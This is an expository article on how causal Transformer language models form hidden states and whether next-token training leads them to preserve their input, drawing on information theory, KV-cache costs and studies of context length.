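# Does next-token prediction make causal language models store their input?

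## How a causal language model turns text into hidden states

A causal language model is a neural network that predicts the next token in a text from the tokens before it, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its prediction gives a probability for every token in a fixed vocabulary. The large language models behind today's chatbots work this way. To turn the text into probabilities, the network computes hidden states, which are vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token in the text at each stage of the calculation.

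A causal language model computes its hidden states from text, which raises the question of how much of the text they preserve and whether someone could recover the words from the hidden states alone. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (Badger, 2026) argues that training on next-token prediction does little to encourage a model to store its whole input there. Whether that is right depends partly on which hidden states there are, what the network uses each one for, and what exactly the training rewards.

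### One phrase through the network

The standard design is the decoder-only Transformer. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the unfinished phrase "So long and thanks for", and it will do here too. Suppose each word is one token, so that the phrase has five positions. (For English this is roughly true. In German, tokens tend to be smaller: a twelve-word title by Einstein comes to 27 of them.)

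The network first looks up each token in a table, the embedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Each row is a vector of *d* numbers. The original Transformer of 2017 used *d* = 512, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B uses *d* = 16,384. In the simplest design, the network then adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, so "so" gets a different vector in "so long" than in "long so". At this stage, the vector for "thanks" depends only on the token and its position, not on the neighbouring words.

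The five vectors now pass through a stack of layers, 126 of them in Llama 3.1 405B. Each layer takes in five vectors of length *d* and outputs five of the same length, in two steps. In the first step, attention, each position gathers information from itself and the earlier positions. In the second, a small feedforward network transforms each position's vector separately. Information therefore moves from one token to another only through attention.

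Jurafsky and Martin give the attention calculation as follows. From the vector $x_i$ at each position the layer computes a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, by multiplying $x_i$ with three learned matrices. Position *i* then compares its query with the keys of all positions *j* up to and including *i*, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

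$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_k})}, \qquad \text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i}\alpha_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. For example, if the scaled comparisons at "and" are 0 for "So", 1 for "long" and 2 for "and", the weights are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The words "thanks" and "for" get no weight because they come later. This restriction makes the model causal. Each layer runs many of these calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own matrices, so one can give weight to the subject of a verb while another gives weight to the previous mention of a name.

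The results do not overwrite the vector. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, the layer adds the output of the heads to the vector that came in, and then adds the output of the feedforward network to that:

$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i^{\,l-1} + \text{Attn}^{\,l}(x_1^{\,l-1},\dots,x_i^{\,l-1}), \qquad x_i^{\,l} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}^{\,l}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

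Both steps also rescale their input first, which the equations leave out. The vector $x_i^{\,l}$ is the hidden state at position *i* and layer *l*. A model with 80 layers produces 400 hidden states for five tokens and 80,000 for a thousand tokens.

To predict the sixth token, the network multiplies the last-layer hidden state of "for" by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each score and dividing the result by the sum of all the exponentials. In Jurafsky and Martin's example with a toy vocabulary of four tokens, scores of 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that" become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

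The hidden state at the last position and the last layer is the last-token state. Much of the dispute is about this vector. Badger calls it "memory". *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) reaches a very different conclusion about what the vector preserves, but also bases its proofs on the last token's representation.

### The loss, and how to measure information

A network with random weights gives useless probabilities, so developers train it on existing text, which already contains the correct next token. The penalty for a prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. In the toy example, the penalty is −ln 0.44, or 0.82 nats, if the phrase continues with "all", and −ln 0.08, or 2.53 nats, if it continues with "that".

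Training does not stop at the end of the phrase to ask for one prediction. Every position makes its own: "So" should lead to "long", "So long" to "and", and so on. Since no position has access to later tokens, the network can make all of these predictions in a single pass without any of them leaking the answer to another. For a text $w_1, w_2, \dots, w_{T+1}$ the loss is their average,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_{t+1}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t)$$

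and dividing by *T* makes no difference to which weights are best, so one may as well think of it as a sum. The sum is long. Developers generally fill the model's whole context window with text, which for Llama 3 means 8,192 tokens and about as many predictions per pass. An optimiser then nudges all the weights in the direction that lowers the total. No term in the loss compares a hidden state with the text that produced it. If hidden states do preserve the input, they do so because it helps with some prediction, or as a by-product.

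Each term is a case of cross-entropy, and two related quantities come up whenever people try to say how much a hidden state holds. The entropy of a distribution *p* measures how uncertain its outcome is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln p(x)$$

The entropy of the four probabilities above is 1.21 nats. The maximum for four tokens is ln 4, or 1.39 nats, when all are equally likely, and the minimum is zero, when one token is certain.

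Cross-entropy involves two distributions, the true one *p* and the model's *q*:

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\ln q(x)$$

Suppose that in real text the phrase continues with the four tokens at rates of exactly 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. A model that gives each token a probability of 0.25 has a cross-entropy of 1.39 nats, which is 0.17 more than the entropy. A model that matched the true rates would have a cross-entropy equal to the entropy, 1.21 nats. No model can do better on average, because the remaining uncertainty is in the language itself. In training, each position in the text has only one actual next token, so *p* puts all its weight on that token and the formula reduces to the penalty described above. A uniform guess over a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, has a cross-entropy of ln 128,000, or 11.8 nats per token.

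Mutual information is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X\mid Y)$$

where $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average entropy of *X* that is left once *Y* is known. Let *X* be the first word of a text, and suppose it is "So" or "Too" with equal probability. Its entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Now someone looks at a hidden state many positions later and names the first word correctly nine times in ten, whichever word it was. The guess leaves 0.33 nats of uncertainty, so the mutual information between guess and word is 0.37 nats. The hidden state itself must carry at least that much about the word, because the guess came from nowhere else.

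The hidden state might carry more information. Mutual information doesn't depend on how hard the information is to decode, so a hidden state could hold the full 0.69 nats in a form that no practical method would extract. The difference between what a hidden state contains and what can be extracted from it explains much of the apparent conflict between findings in this area.

### Earlier positions stay available

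When a model writes text, it picks a token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the input and predicts again. Suppose it picks "all". The new sixth position attends to the five earlier ones, which requires their keys and values at every layer. A later token cannot change anything at an earlier position, so the software keeps the old keys and values in memory, in the key-value cache (KV cache), instead of recomputing them. The keys and values at a layer are linear projections of that layer's hidden states, and the cache holds these projections for every past position (*InfoFlow KV*, 2026). Wesch, Liu and Niehues (2026) point out in *KV²* that continuing from the cache gives the same output distribution as running the entire text through the network again.

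A Transformer can continue a text without compressing all of it into one vector. Older recurrent networks had to compress it, because they carried a single fixed-size state from word to word and could not recover information lost from that state. Each Transformer prediction does pass through one vector at the end, but that vector needs to carry only what that prediction requires. The next position can retrieve other information from the stored keys and values of every token.

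The price is memory. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, gives the size of the cache in bytes for a text of *s* tokens as

$$B(s) = 2\,L\,n_{kv}\,d_h\,s\,w$$

with *L* layers, $n_{kv}$ key-value heads per layer, vectors of length $d_h$ in each head and *w* bytes per number; the 2 is there because keys and values both need space. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and vectors of length 128, at two bytes per number, which makes 327,680 bytes for each token. A text of 128,000 tokens takes 42 gigabytes. The last-token state of the same model has 8,192 numbers and fits in 16,384 bytes, however long the text is. That is a twentieth of what the cache stores for a single token, and about one part in 2.6 million of what it stores for the long text. Other designs store less per token (DeepSeek-V2, which compresses keys and values, needs 69,120 bytes), but in all of those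 that Singh compares the total still grows in proportion to the length.

Even if the last-token state has lost the first paragraph, the model as a whole can still retain it.

### Which predictions a hidden state feeds

The last layer differs from the others in a way that is easy to overlook. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, write the flow of information in two lines:

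$$r_i^{k} = h^{k}(r_1^{k-1},\dots,r_i^{k-1}), \qquad \hat{x}_{i+1} = h^{L+1}(r_i^{L})$$

The hidden state $r_i^k$ at layer *k* and position *i* depends on the hidden states one layer down at positions 1 to *i*. The prediction $\hat{x}_{i+1}$ depends only on the last-layer hidden state at position *i*.

In a network with three layers, the layer 1 hidden state of "thanks", the fourth token, goes into layer 2 at "thanks", at "for", and at every later position. Its layer 2 hidden state goes into layer 3 at the same positions. There is no attention after layer 3, so the layer 3 hidden state goes only to the unembedding matrix, which produces the probabilities for the token after "thanks". It isn't cached, because the keys and values at layer 3 come from the output of layer 2. During generation, a last-layer hidden state therefore affects the rest of the text only through the token that the software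 picks from its probabilities.

Exactly one term of the training loss depends on a given last-layer hidden state, but a hidden state in a lower layer can affect the loss term at its own position and, through attention, the terms at all later positions. An argument that starts from "the model only has to predict one token" therefore fits the last layer much better than the layers below it.

We can tell from the architecture what a vector is used for, but not what it contains. Because every layer adds to the vector it receives, traces of earlier computation can persist to the top layer even when the final prediction doesn't use them, and nothing in the architecture forces a layer to remove them. Jurafsky and Martin describe the vector as mostly representing the current token in the lower layers and usually representing the following token near the top. We have to measure how complete this shift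 is and how much of the earlier text the vector retains.

### Why anyone wants one vector for a whole text

Even if the cache is enough for the model, what a single vector holds still matters, partly because search depends on it. Badger describes the usual method, in which a system cuts documents into chunks, computes one vector for each chunk and one for the user's query, and ranks the chunks by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the query's. The system can compute the chunk vectors before anyone searches, and each comparison takes little compute. But the search cannot match a detail that had no effect on the chunk's vector.

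Another reason is that long contexts take a lot of memory. At a million tokens, the cache of Llama-3-70B reaches 328 gigabytes by Singh's formula, more than four Nvidia H100 accelerators can hold. Engineers already shrink the cache by storing its numbers at lower precision or by discarding positions that seem unimportant. Singh warns that discarding is irreversible, and that tasks whose answers may be anywhere in the text fail abruptly once too little of the cache remains. Replacing a whole chunk of text with one vector is a much more extreme form of this compression.

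It would also save computation. Attention compares every token with every earlier one, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length *n*. Badger considers splitting the text into *s* chunks, turning each into a vector and letting the model attend to the vectors. The first stage then takes about $s(n/s)^2$ comparisons and the second about $s^2$. These are equal when $s = n^{2/3}$, which makes the total proportional to $n^{4/3}$. For a million tokens, that means 10,000 chunks of 100 tokens and on the order of 100 million comparisons at each stage, compared with a trillion for full attention.

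These savings depend on the vector containing whatever any later prediction might need, because later predictions cannot go back to the tokens it replaced. The cache never has to meet this condition. Badger notes that it is usually impossible to say in advance which tokens a later prediction will need.

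## The argument that predicting one token does not require storing the input

Badger makes the case in one paragraph. It is easier to test as separate steps:

1. To predict any one token, a model usually needs only a few of the earlier tokens.
2. Nobody can say in advance which ones, because a text may refer back to anything in it.
3. The model has access to the whole input each time it makes a prediction.
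4. The task maps many inputs to one output: a long sequence goes in and a single token comes out. Maps of this kind usually have no inverse, so nothing guarantees that the vectors in between preserve the input.
5. A model can therefore minimise its loss without vectors that hold much of the input, and next-token training is unlikely to produce such vectors.

The last step contains two claims: a model can do without information-rich vectors, and training is unlikely to produce them. The second needs more support because it is a prediction about the result of training, while the first only concerns what is possible.

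A few months before Badger, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that Transformers "lack an inherent incentive" to compress the past, because attention lets them look up old tokens whenever they need them. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) gives the same reason for adding a second training objective. Badger reaches a similar view but gives at least as much weight to the many-to-one task, which is weaker support than the model's access to earlier tokens.

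### Ten letters and a repeat

Suppose every text in a training set consists of ten letters chosen at random from A, B, C and D, followed by the same ten letters. One such text is CADBBACDABCADBBACDAB. Each random letter carries 2 bits (one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats), so the ten letters carry 20 bits. There are 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, possible ten-letter strings.

No model can beat chance on the first ten letters, but a perfect model is always right from the eleventh on. After the tenth letter, the last-token state has to predict C, which takes only 2 bits. The state could be identical for all 262,144 strings that begin with C. One position later it has to predict A, which also takes 2 bits, and no position requires more.

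A recurrent model, which has only its running state to go on, must hold all 20 bits at the tenth letter. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, prove a general version of this. If a model's state can take $|S|$ different values, its probability of failing to copy a random string of *L* letters from an alphabet of *D* letters satisfies

$$\text{error} > 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

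A state of 10 bits can take 1,024 values, so the model fails on more than 99.9% of ten-letter strings. Even with 19 bits, it fails on more than half.

A Transformer can fetch the letters one at a time. After the tenth letter it attends to position 1, after the eleventh to position 2, and so on. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer Transformer that instead copies by finding the previous occurrence of the last few letters and outputting the letter that followed them. In their experiments, the best fixed-state models needed about 100 times as many examples as Transformers to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters.

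The lookup works only if every position still holds its own letter at the layer the later position reads from. This is certain at the bottom of the network, but higher up it depends on how the layers have changed the vector. The table gives the minimum number of bits about the original ten letters that a perfect predictor needs at four moments.

| Tokens read so far | Last-token state | Hidden states at all positions | Running state of a recurrent model |
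|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| 15 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two right-hand columns are the same. A Transformer that can look back at earlier tokens still has to store as much information, but it can leave that information where it came in. Jelassi and colleagues note that a Transformer's memory use for copying is close to the theoretical minimum.

*The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to prove that a model can predict the next token perfectly without keeping the earlier input in its last-token state. The texts are ACA and BCB, with equal probability. The second letter is always C, so a perfect predictor may have the same last-token state after "A" as after "B". The states after "AC" and "BC" have to differ because the next letters differ. A transformer can produce different states there because it processes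 the whole text so far at each position. A recurrent model that merged the two states after the first letter could not separate them later.

### How much each premise supports

The argument about the last-token state barely depends on how few tokens a prediction needs in real text, which has to be measured. The state only needs enough information to specify the prediction, however much the model had to read to make it. If the four possible letters in the example were numbered 0 to 3, and the eleventh token were determined by the remainder after dividing the sum of the ten letters by four, the model would need every letter, but the last-token state would still need only 2 bits.

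When predicting real language, the network outputs a whole set of probabilities, which can differ at least slightly for every text. If "all" should have a probability of 0.44 after one text and 0.43 after another, the two last-token states have to differ. Badger describes the output as a single token, which makes the task many-to-one by definition, but a map from texts to probabilities need not be many-to-one. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* argues that the map from texts to hidden states is not many-to-one, even though some components of the network merge different inputs. The last-token state may therefore need to hold information about many features of the text, to the extent that each shifts the probabilities. The argument from predicting one token doesn't quantify this information, but it does make it implausible that good prediction requires the exact wording of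 the first page.

Uncertainty about which tokens will matter later affects recurrent models and Transformers differently. Suppose that after the ten letters the text gives a number and then the letter at that position. Predicting that letter uses only 2 of the 20 bits, but a recurrent model has to hold all 20 because any number could come next. A Transformer can look up the letter once the number appears, so its last-token state need not store the earlier letters in advance. Each earlier position should still keep its own letter available. Training can encourage this through the losses at later positions. Rofin and colleagues separate out the contribution of these losses to the gradient.

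Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, present the most serious case against the argument. Information that doesn't help predict the next token may help predict one ten tokens later, and if the model has dropped it by then, its loss will be higher. They cite a theorem that optimal next-token prediction in a recurrent network requires a state with all the information about the past that is useful for predicting the entire future. For Transformers, they hypothesize that this information must be present at each position, spread over the layers.

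The hypothesis fails as a claim about what *must* happen, because in the ten-letter text a Transformer can leave the second to ninth letters at their own positions and never copy them to the tenth. But Shai and colleagues also looked at what trained Transformers do. One of their data sources repeatedly emits two random bits, then 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they are the same. An observer who doesn't know where in the cycle the text began passes through 36 possible states of belief, many of which give the same probabilities for the next bit. Linear regression could not recover these beliefs from the trained network's last layer alone, but it could recover them from all layers at one position taken together. Distances between the recovered beliefs closely matched distances between the true ones (R² of 0.95), and matched differences in the next-bit probabilities much less well (R² of 0.31).

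So at a given position, the network carried information that the next prediction didn't require, and most of it was gone, or at least no longer linearly readable, by the last layer. In a second process, where different beliefs usually imply different next-token probabilities, the beliefs remained readable in the last layer. Both results fit the view that the last layer is used for one prediction and the lower layers for more than one. They come from very small systems, with vocabularies of two or three tokens. A belief state also contains much less information than a copy of the input, since many different texts lead to the same one. In the ten-letter example, it contains no information once the repeat is complete.

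### A many-to-one task can leave the input intact

Two models could store different amounts of the ten-letter text. In one, the last-token state after the tenth letter contains only the next letter, C. In the other, it contains all ten letters, but the unembedding matrix responds only to the part that encodes the first letter. Both models make the same predictions, so their loss is the same and does not favour either one.

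In *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, Achille and Soatto (2017) call a representation *sufficient* if it preserves all the input's information about the target, and *minimal* if it is sufficient and holds as little other information about the input as possible. Here the target is the next letter. Both states are sufficient, but only the 2-bit state is minimal, because the other holds 18 extra bits. Next-token training rewards sufficiency. Badger's premises show that there is no pressure to keep the extra bits. Pressure to discard them would have to come from something other than next-token training, and without it they may remain.

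Image classification provides an older and more extreme case. A classifier for the ImageNet benchmark turns a photograph of about 150,000 numbers into one of 1,000 labels, which is at most 10 bits. Many researchers assumed that such a network succeeds by gradually throwing away irrelevant detail. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built one that could not throw anything away before its final stage. It splits the hidden state into two halves and, apart from a reversible reshuffling of the entries, each block computes

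$$x_{j+1} = \tilde{x}_j, \qquad \tilde{x}_{j+1} = x_j + F(\tilde{x}_j)$$

*F* can be any small network, even one without an inverse. To undo the block, one reads off $\tilde{x}_j$, computes $F(\tilde{x}_j)$ again and subtracts it. Repeating this block by block recovers the original photograph.

The invertible network got 24.7% of its first guesses wrong, the same as a standard network, ResNet, but it had 181 million parameters to ResNet's 26 million. A version with 29 million parameters got 26.7% wrong, against 25.2% for the closest non-invertible design. Invertibility therefore reduced accuracy somewhat at similar size, but a many-to-one task did not force the hidden states to lose the input.

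Here the design guaranteed that the input survived. A language model has no such guarantee, so the experiment does not show how much of the input survives ordinary training. It shows only that a many-to-one task does not force the hidden states to lose information. The inverse was also very sensitive to small changes in many directions. Some of the input's detail was stored in differences so small that a little noise would have erased them.

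### What could push the input out

Noise is one reason a model might discard parts of its input. Suppose the last-token state were a single number between 0 and 1. Storing all ten letters in it would require about a million distinct values, spaced a millionth apart. Storing only the next letter requires four values, which could be a third apart. Random disturbances of a hundredth would therefore destroy most of the information about the ten letters, but the next letter would still be recoverable if it were stored alone. Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen entries during training, is a common source of such noise.

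Limited width has a similar effect. Achille and Soatto prove that if a later layer remains sufficient for the target, it can hold no more irrelevant information than the total that gets through from the layer before, minus what the target requires. In the ten-letter example, if the channel carries 5 bits and the next letter takes 2, at most 3 bits can concern the other nine letters. Real models have far more room. Jelassi and colleagues calculate that 1,000 numbers at 32 bits each could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Width alone therefore does not force a model to drop anything from an input of a few hundred tokens, though it does for a million tokens.

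Weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, is a subtler pressure against storing the input. Weights that carry the other nine letters into the last-token state do not lower the loss after the tenth letter, but they still add to the penalty. If they serve no other purpose, training should shrink them. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) proves a strong form of this for certain networks with a wide first layer and at least two linear layers at the end. In these networks, training with weight decay brings all the training examples of a class to the same vector. In the ten-letter example, such a collapse would give all 262,144 strings beginning with C the same state. However, the proof does not cover Transformers, and weight decay cannot merge inputs when the architecture makes merging impossible, as in *i-RevNet*, which was also trained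 with weight decay.

Small Transformers can come close to collapse. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained them on 800 three-token inputs, such as an identification number followed by "dark red" and "small circle", for which the correct output was "red circle". Each example required only one prediction, which closely matches Badger's description of the task. Early in training, the last-layer states grouped inputs by shared colour or shape. After 10,000 passes through the data, these states depended mostly on the output label in the larger models, although earlier layers could retain more of the structure. Language models typically see most of their training text only once, so they may never come this close to collapse.

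Language models also have a different target, because a context in real text can have several possible next tokens. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) analyse an idealised model in which the last-layer vectors can take any values. As the penalty on the vectors' size goes to zero, the vectors for contexts with the same set of possible next tokens collapse towards the same direction. But even in this limit, they keep any differences the model needs to give those tokens the right probabilities.

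In full-sized language models, hidden states that precede the same token remain far apart. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, grouped late-layer hidden states from 14 models by the token that actually came next. Between 79% and 91% of the variance was within these groups, with one outlier at 69%, and this share varied little across a hundredfold range in model size. Complete collapse would have left no variance within the groups. Some of this variance must reflect the prediction itself, since the same token can follow contexts that call for very different probabilities. The rest may be information about the input that the prediction doesn't need, but variance alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

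### What the argument predicts

If the argument is right, the last-token state need not hold more information about the input as the text gets longer. The model makes one prediction from that state whether the input has ten tokens or a thousand, so the share of the input it holds should fall with length. Larger models also make only one prediction from it, so their states won't necessarily hold much more of the input. Badger's attempts to reconstruct text from these states mostly fail, which is consistent with the argument. Recovering a whole text from one would be evidence against the forecast that states holding a whole text are unlikely to arise. It wouldn't refute the premises, which allow a state to hold more than its prediction requires.

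The argument is no reason to expect the hidden states at all positions together to lose information about the input. The lower layers likely keep most tokens available near where they occurred, even when the last-token state contains little information about them.

The third premise does not apply to models that cannot look back at earlier tokens, such as recurrent models and memory models, whose decoder sees vectors in place of the tokens of earlier chunks. Next-token training does push these models to keep the input, but only the details that help predict later text. In the ten-letter text, that means every letter. Ordinary prose seldom repeats itself so exactly, so a model could drop most of the wording with little increase in its average loss. This may be why Badger finds little of the input in the vectors of memory models trained only on next-token prediction.

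## How many earlier tokens a prediction needs

Badger's first premise is that predicting a token usually takes only a few of the earlier ones. The obvious test is to measure how much worse a predictor does when given only a window of the last *L* tokens than one given all the earlier tokens.

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If *p* is the distribution over next tokens given the full text and *q* is the distribution given only the window,

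$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

This is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of *p*, so it is the second predictor's extra loss from not seeing the missing text. It was 0.17 nats for the uniform guess about how "So long and thanks for" continues.

### Why short windows do well on average

Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved a limit on this extra loss that holds for any source of sequences. Let *I* be the mutual information between everything before a point in the text and everything after it. Then, averaged over positions, the best predictor with a window of *L* tokens satisfies

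$$\text{average KL error} \le \frac{I}{L}$$

If *I* is 100 nats, using a window of 1,000 tokens adds at most 0.1 nats to the loss per prediction, and using a window of 100 tokens adds at most 1 nat. With an extra loss of 0.1 nats, the predictor typically gives the correct token about 10% less probability than it could have. With an extra loss of 1 nat, the probability is typically lower by a factor of 2.7.

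To see why this works, picture someone who opens a novel in the middle, next to someone who has read it from the start. The newcomer predicts badly at first. When a character calls the narrator Anna, the newcomer is surprised and the other reader isn't. But the surprise is informative: the newcomer now knows the name and won't pay for it again. In general, the newcomer's expected extra loss on a token equals the information that this token gives about the unread part, over and above what the tokens since then have already given. These amounts cannot add up to more than the unread part and the rest of the book have in common. If the newcomer starts at position τ,

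$$\sum_{t=\tau}^{\tau+L-1} I(x_{<\tau}\,;\,x_t \mid x_\tau,\dots,x_{t-1}) \;\le\; I$$

so over *L* tokens the newcomer's average extra loss is at most *I/L*. A predictor with a window of *L* tokens sees at least as much as the newcomer at each of these positions, so it does no worse. Cutting the whole text into blocks of *L* tokens and repeating the argument for each gives the result.

The bound can be nearly exact. Suppose that the ten random letters from A, B, C and D repeat forever instead of once. Past and future then share 20 bits of information, or 13.9 nats. A window of nine letters leaves out the letter ten places back, which is the same as the next one, so the predictor has to guess among four letters. Its error is 1.39 nats, and the bound allows 1.54. Adding one more letter to the window reduces the error to zero.

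Sharan and colleagues also describe a repeating sequence that can be predicted from a short window. Their source repeats one fixed string of *n* bits forever, and the predictor knows the string. Each bit equals the one *n* places back, so the dependency can be arbitrarily long. But the only information in the earlier bits that helps predict later ones is the current place in the cycle, which is at most ln *n* nats. For a random string of 1,024 bits, that is 6.9 nats. The last 20 bits almost always identify the place, because the chance that they also occur at one of the other 1,023 places is about one in a thousand.

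The two cases differ in whether the repeated string is new. If the predictor learned the string in training, it needs the window only to find its place in the string, but it has to get all of a new string from the text. Spelling, grammar, stock phrases and famous facts, which make up much of language, are like the learned string. They are in the model's weights, so they contribute nothing to *I*. Names, numbers and plot events are like the new string and have to come from the text.

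The result covers what a predictor can do with a window, but not how hard it is to learn to do it. A predictor that learned by counting what followed each possible window would need text that grows exponentially with *L*. Sharan and colleagues show that for some sources no efficient algorithm can avoid this growth, given a standard type of assumption about which problems are hard to compute.

### What a small average error can hide

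Sharan and colleagues warn that a predictor can need far more memory than *I*. A summary of the past that keeps everything useful for predicting the future must carry at least *I* nats, but for some sources even the shortest such summary has an average length exponential in *I*. A small *I* is therefore no evidence that a small hidden state would be enough for perfect prediction.

Average error is also a poor guide when a few links between distant tokens matter a lot. Suppose the last chapter of a 100,000-token detective novel names the murderer. If a short window adds 10 nats of error on that name and none anywhere else, the average error is only 0.0001 nats per token, even though the predictor does badly on the name. Sharan and colleagues therefore suggest that, for language, their theorem may count as a negative result about average error. They propose testing predictors only at selected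 positions, much as questions about a text do, or giving more weight to rare tokens.

The training loss is also an average over positions, so learning a rare link between distant tokens lowers it only slightly, even when any reader would consider that link essential. With enough training, this small reduction may still be sufficient for the model to learn the link.

### Shared information grows with the text

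The bound is useful only if *I* is finite and reasonably small, and for natural language it may be neither. Claude Shannon estimated the entropy of English by having people guess the next letter of a text. *Excess entropy in natural language* (2011) reports that Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's graph on logarithmic axes in 1990.

According to *Excess entropy in natural language*, Hilberg conjectured from about a dozen points lying close to a straight line that the entropy of a text of *n* characters grows roughly as √*n*. Researchers now mostly work with a weaker version, in which the mutual information between two adjacent blocks of *n* tokens grows as $n^\beta$, with β between 0 and 1. This is faster than for a source with a fixed number of unknown parameters, where *Hilberg Exponents* (2014) reports that estimates grow only logarithmically.

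In *L²M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) tested the conjecture with Llama 3.1 405B. The model predicted the second half of a passage twice, once with the first half as context and once without it. The difference in total loss estimated the mutual information between the halves. On books from before 1919 and on Wikipedia, this estimate followed a power law over thousands of tokens. A second method, which pairs each second half with a first half from a different passage, gave similar curves.

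The exponent is much less certain than the growth itself. Hilberg's data suggested 0.5, and a later study based on text compression found 0.95, which is probably too high. When Chen and colleagues split passages unequally, their fitted exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83, depending on the corpus and method. Chen and colleagues think these exponents are too low, because even a very large model misses some dependencies in long passages.

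If the growth never stops, *I* is infinite and so is *I/L* for any window length *L*, so the bound doesn't limit the error. A weaker bound still holds, because the proof only uses $I_L$, the information that the past shares with the next *L* tokens. The average error is at most $I_L/L$, and if $I_L$ grows as $L^\beta$, this bound falls as $L^{\beta-1}$. *Bounds for Algorithmic Mutual Information and a Unifilar Order Estimator* (2020) shows that, for a source whose statistics don't change over time, $I_L$ has the same growth exponent as the mutual information between adjacent blocks. The paper writes $I_L$ as the entropy of a block minus its long-run average.

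The table compares a constant *I* of 100 nats with an $I_L$ of $2L^{0.8}$ nats. The second formula resembles one of the curves that Chen and colleagues fitted to finite passages, but the numbers are only an illustration.

| Window (tokens) | Bound with constant *I* (nats) | Bound with growing $I_L$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 |
| 100,000 | 0.001 | 0.20 |

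If *I* is constant, doubling the window halves the bound, but if *I* grows with an exponent of 0.8, halving the bound takes a window 32 times as long. Theory alone therefore doesn't guarantee that a window of a few hundred tokens is nearly as good as the full text.

### How much the distant text helps

Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, directly measured how the loss falls as a model sees more text, using four models of between 1 and 8 billion parameters. On web pages, the average loss kept falling up to about 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens, with no sign of levelling off. The result was similar for Wikipedia, but the loss on poems seemed to level off. Shannon had thought the curve for English flattened at around 100 characters.

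As the context grew, a rising share of tokens became almost certain, while uncertainty about the rest fell slowly. Each effect accounted for about half of the fall in average entropy. The average alone therefore doesn't show that a long context sometimes nearly determines the next token.

What hidden states need to store depends on how the distant text helps prediction. If it mainly reveals the topic and style with growing precision, a compact summary could replace it. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) describes a model of this type, in which entropy falls slowly because of growing certainty about the grammar behind the text. But the distant text might also supply particular details, which a summary would have to include. Scheibner and colleagues point out that if a shared topic explained everything, the text would have to be extremely predictable once the topic was known,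 with less than half a bit of entropy per character.

Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, separated the effect of word order from that of word choice by comparing real context with the same words scrambled, which leaves most clues to the topic intact. The extra benefit of the correct order fell roughly as 1/*d* with distance *d*, across ten corpora from six language families. Under such a law, the stretch from 100 to 1,000 words back contributes as much in total as the stretch from 10 to 100, but it has ten times as many words, so each contributes a tenth as much on average. Dropping all the distant words hurts prediction more than dropping any one of them, which usually makes almost no difference.

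These measurements depend on how well the models use context, so a model may appear to need little context because it hasn't learned to use more. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) argues that a training set of a given size lets a model exploit dependencies only up to a certain distance. Similarly, in a model that Scheibner and colleagues trained, the loss at short contexts leveled off early, while the loss at long contexts kept improving.

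### The shortest window that gives the right token

Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Short-Context Dominance*, come closest to testing Badger's premise as stated, because they look at predictions one by one. They define the minimal context length of a prediction as the smallest number of most recent tokens with which the model

- ranks the actual next token first, and
- gives it a probability at least 0.2 higher than the runner-up's.

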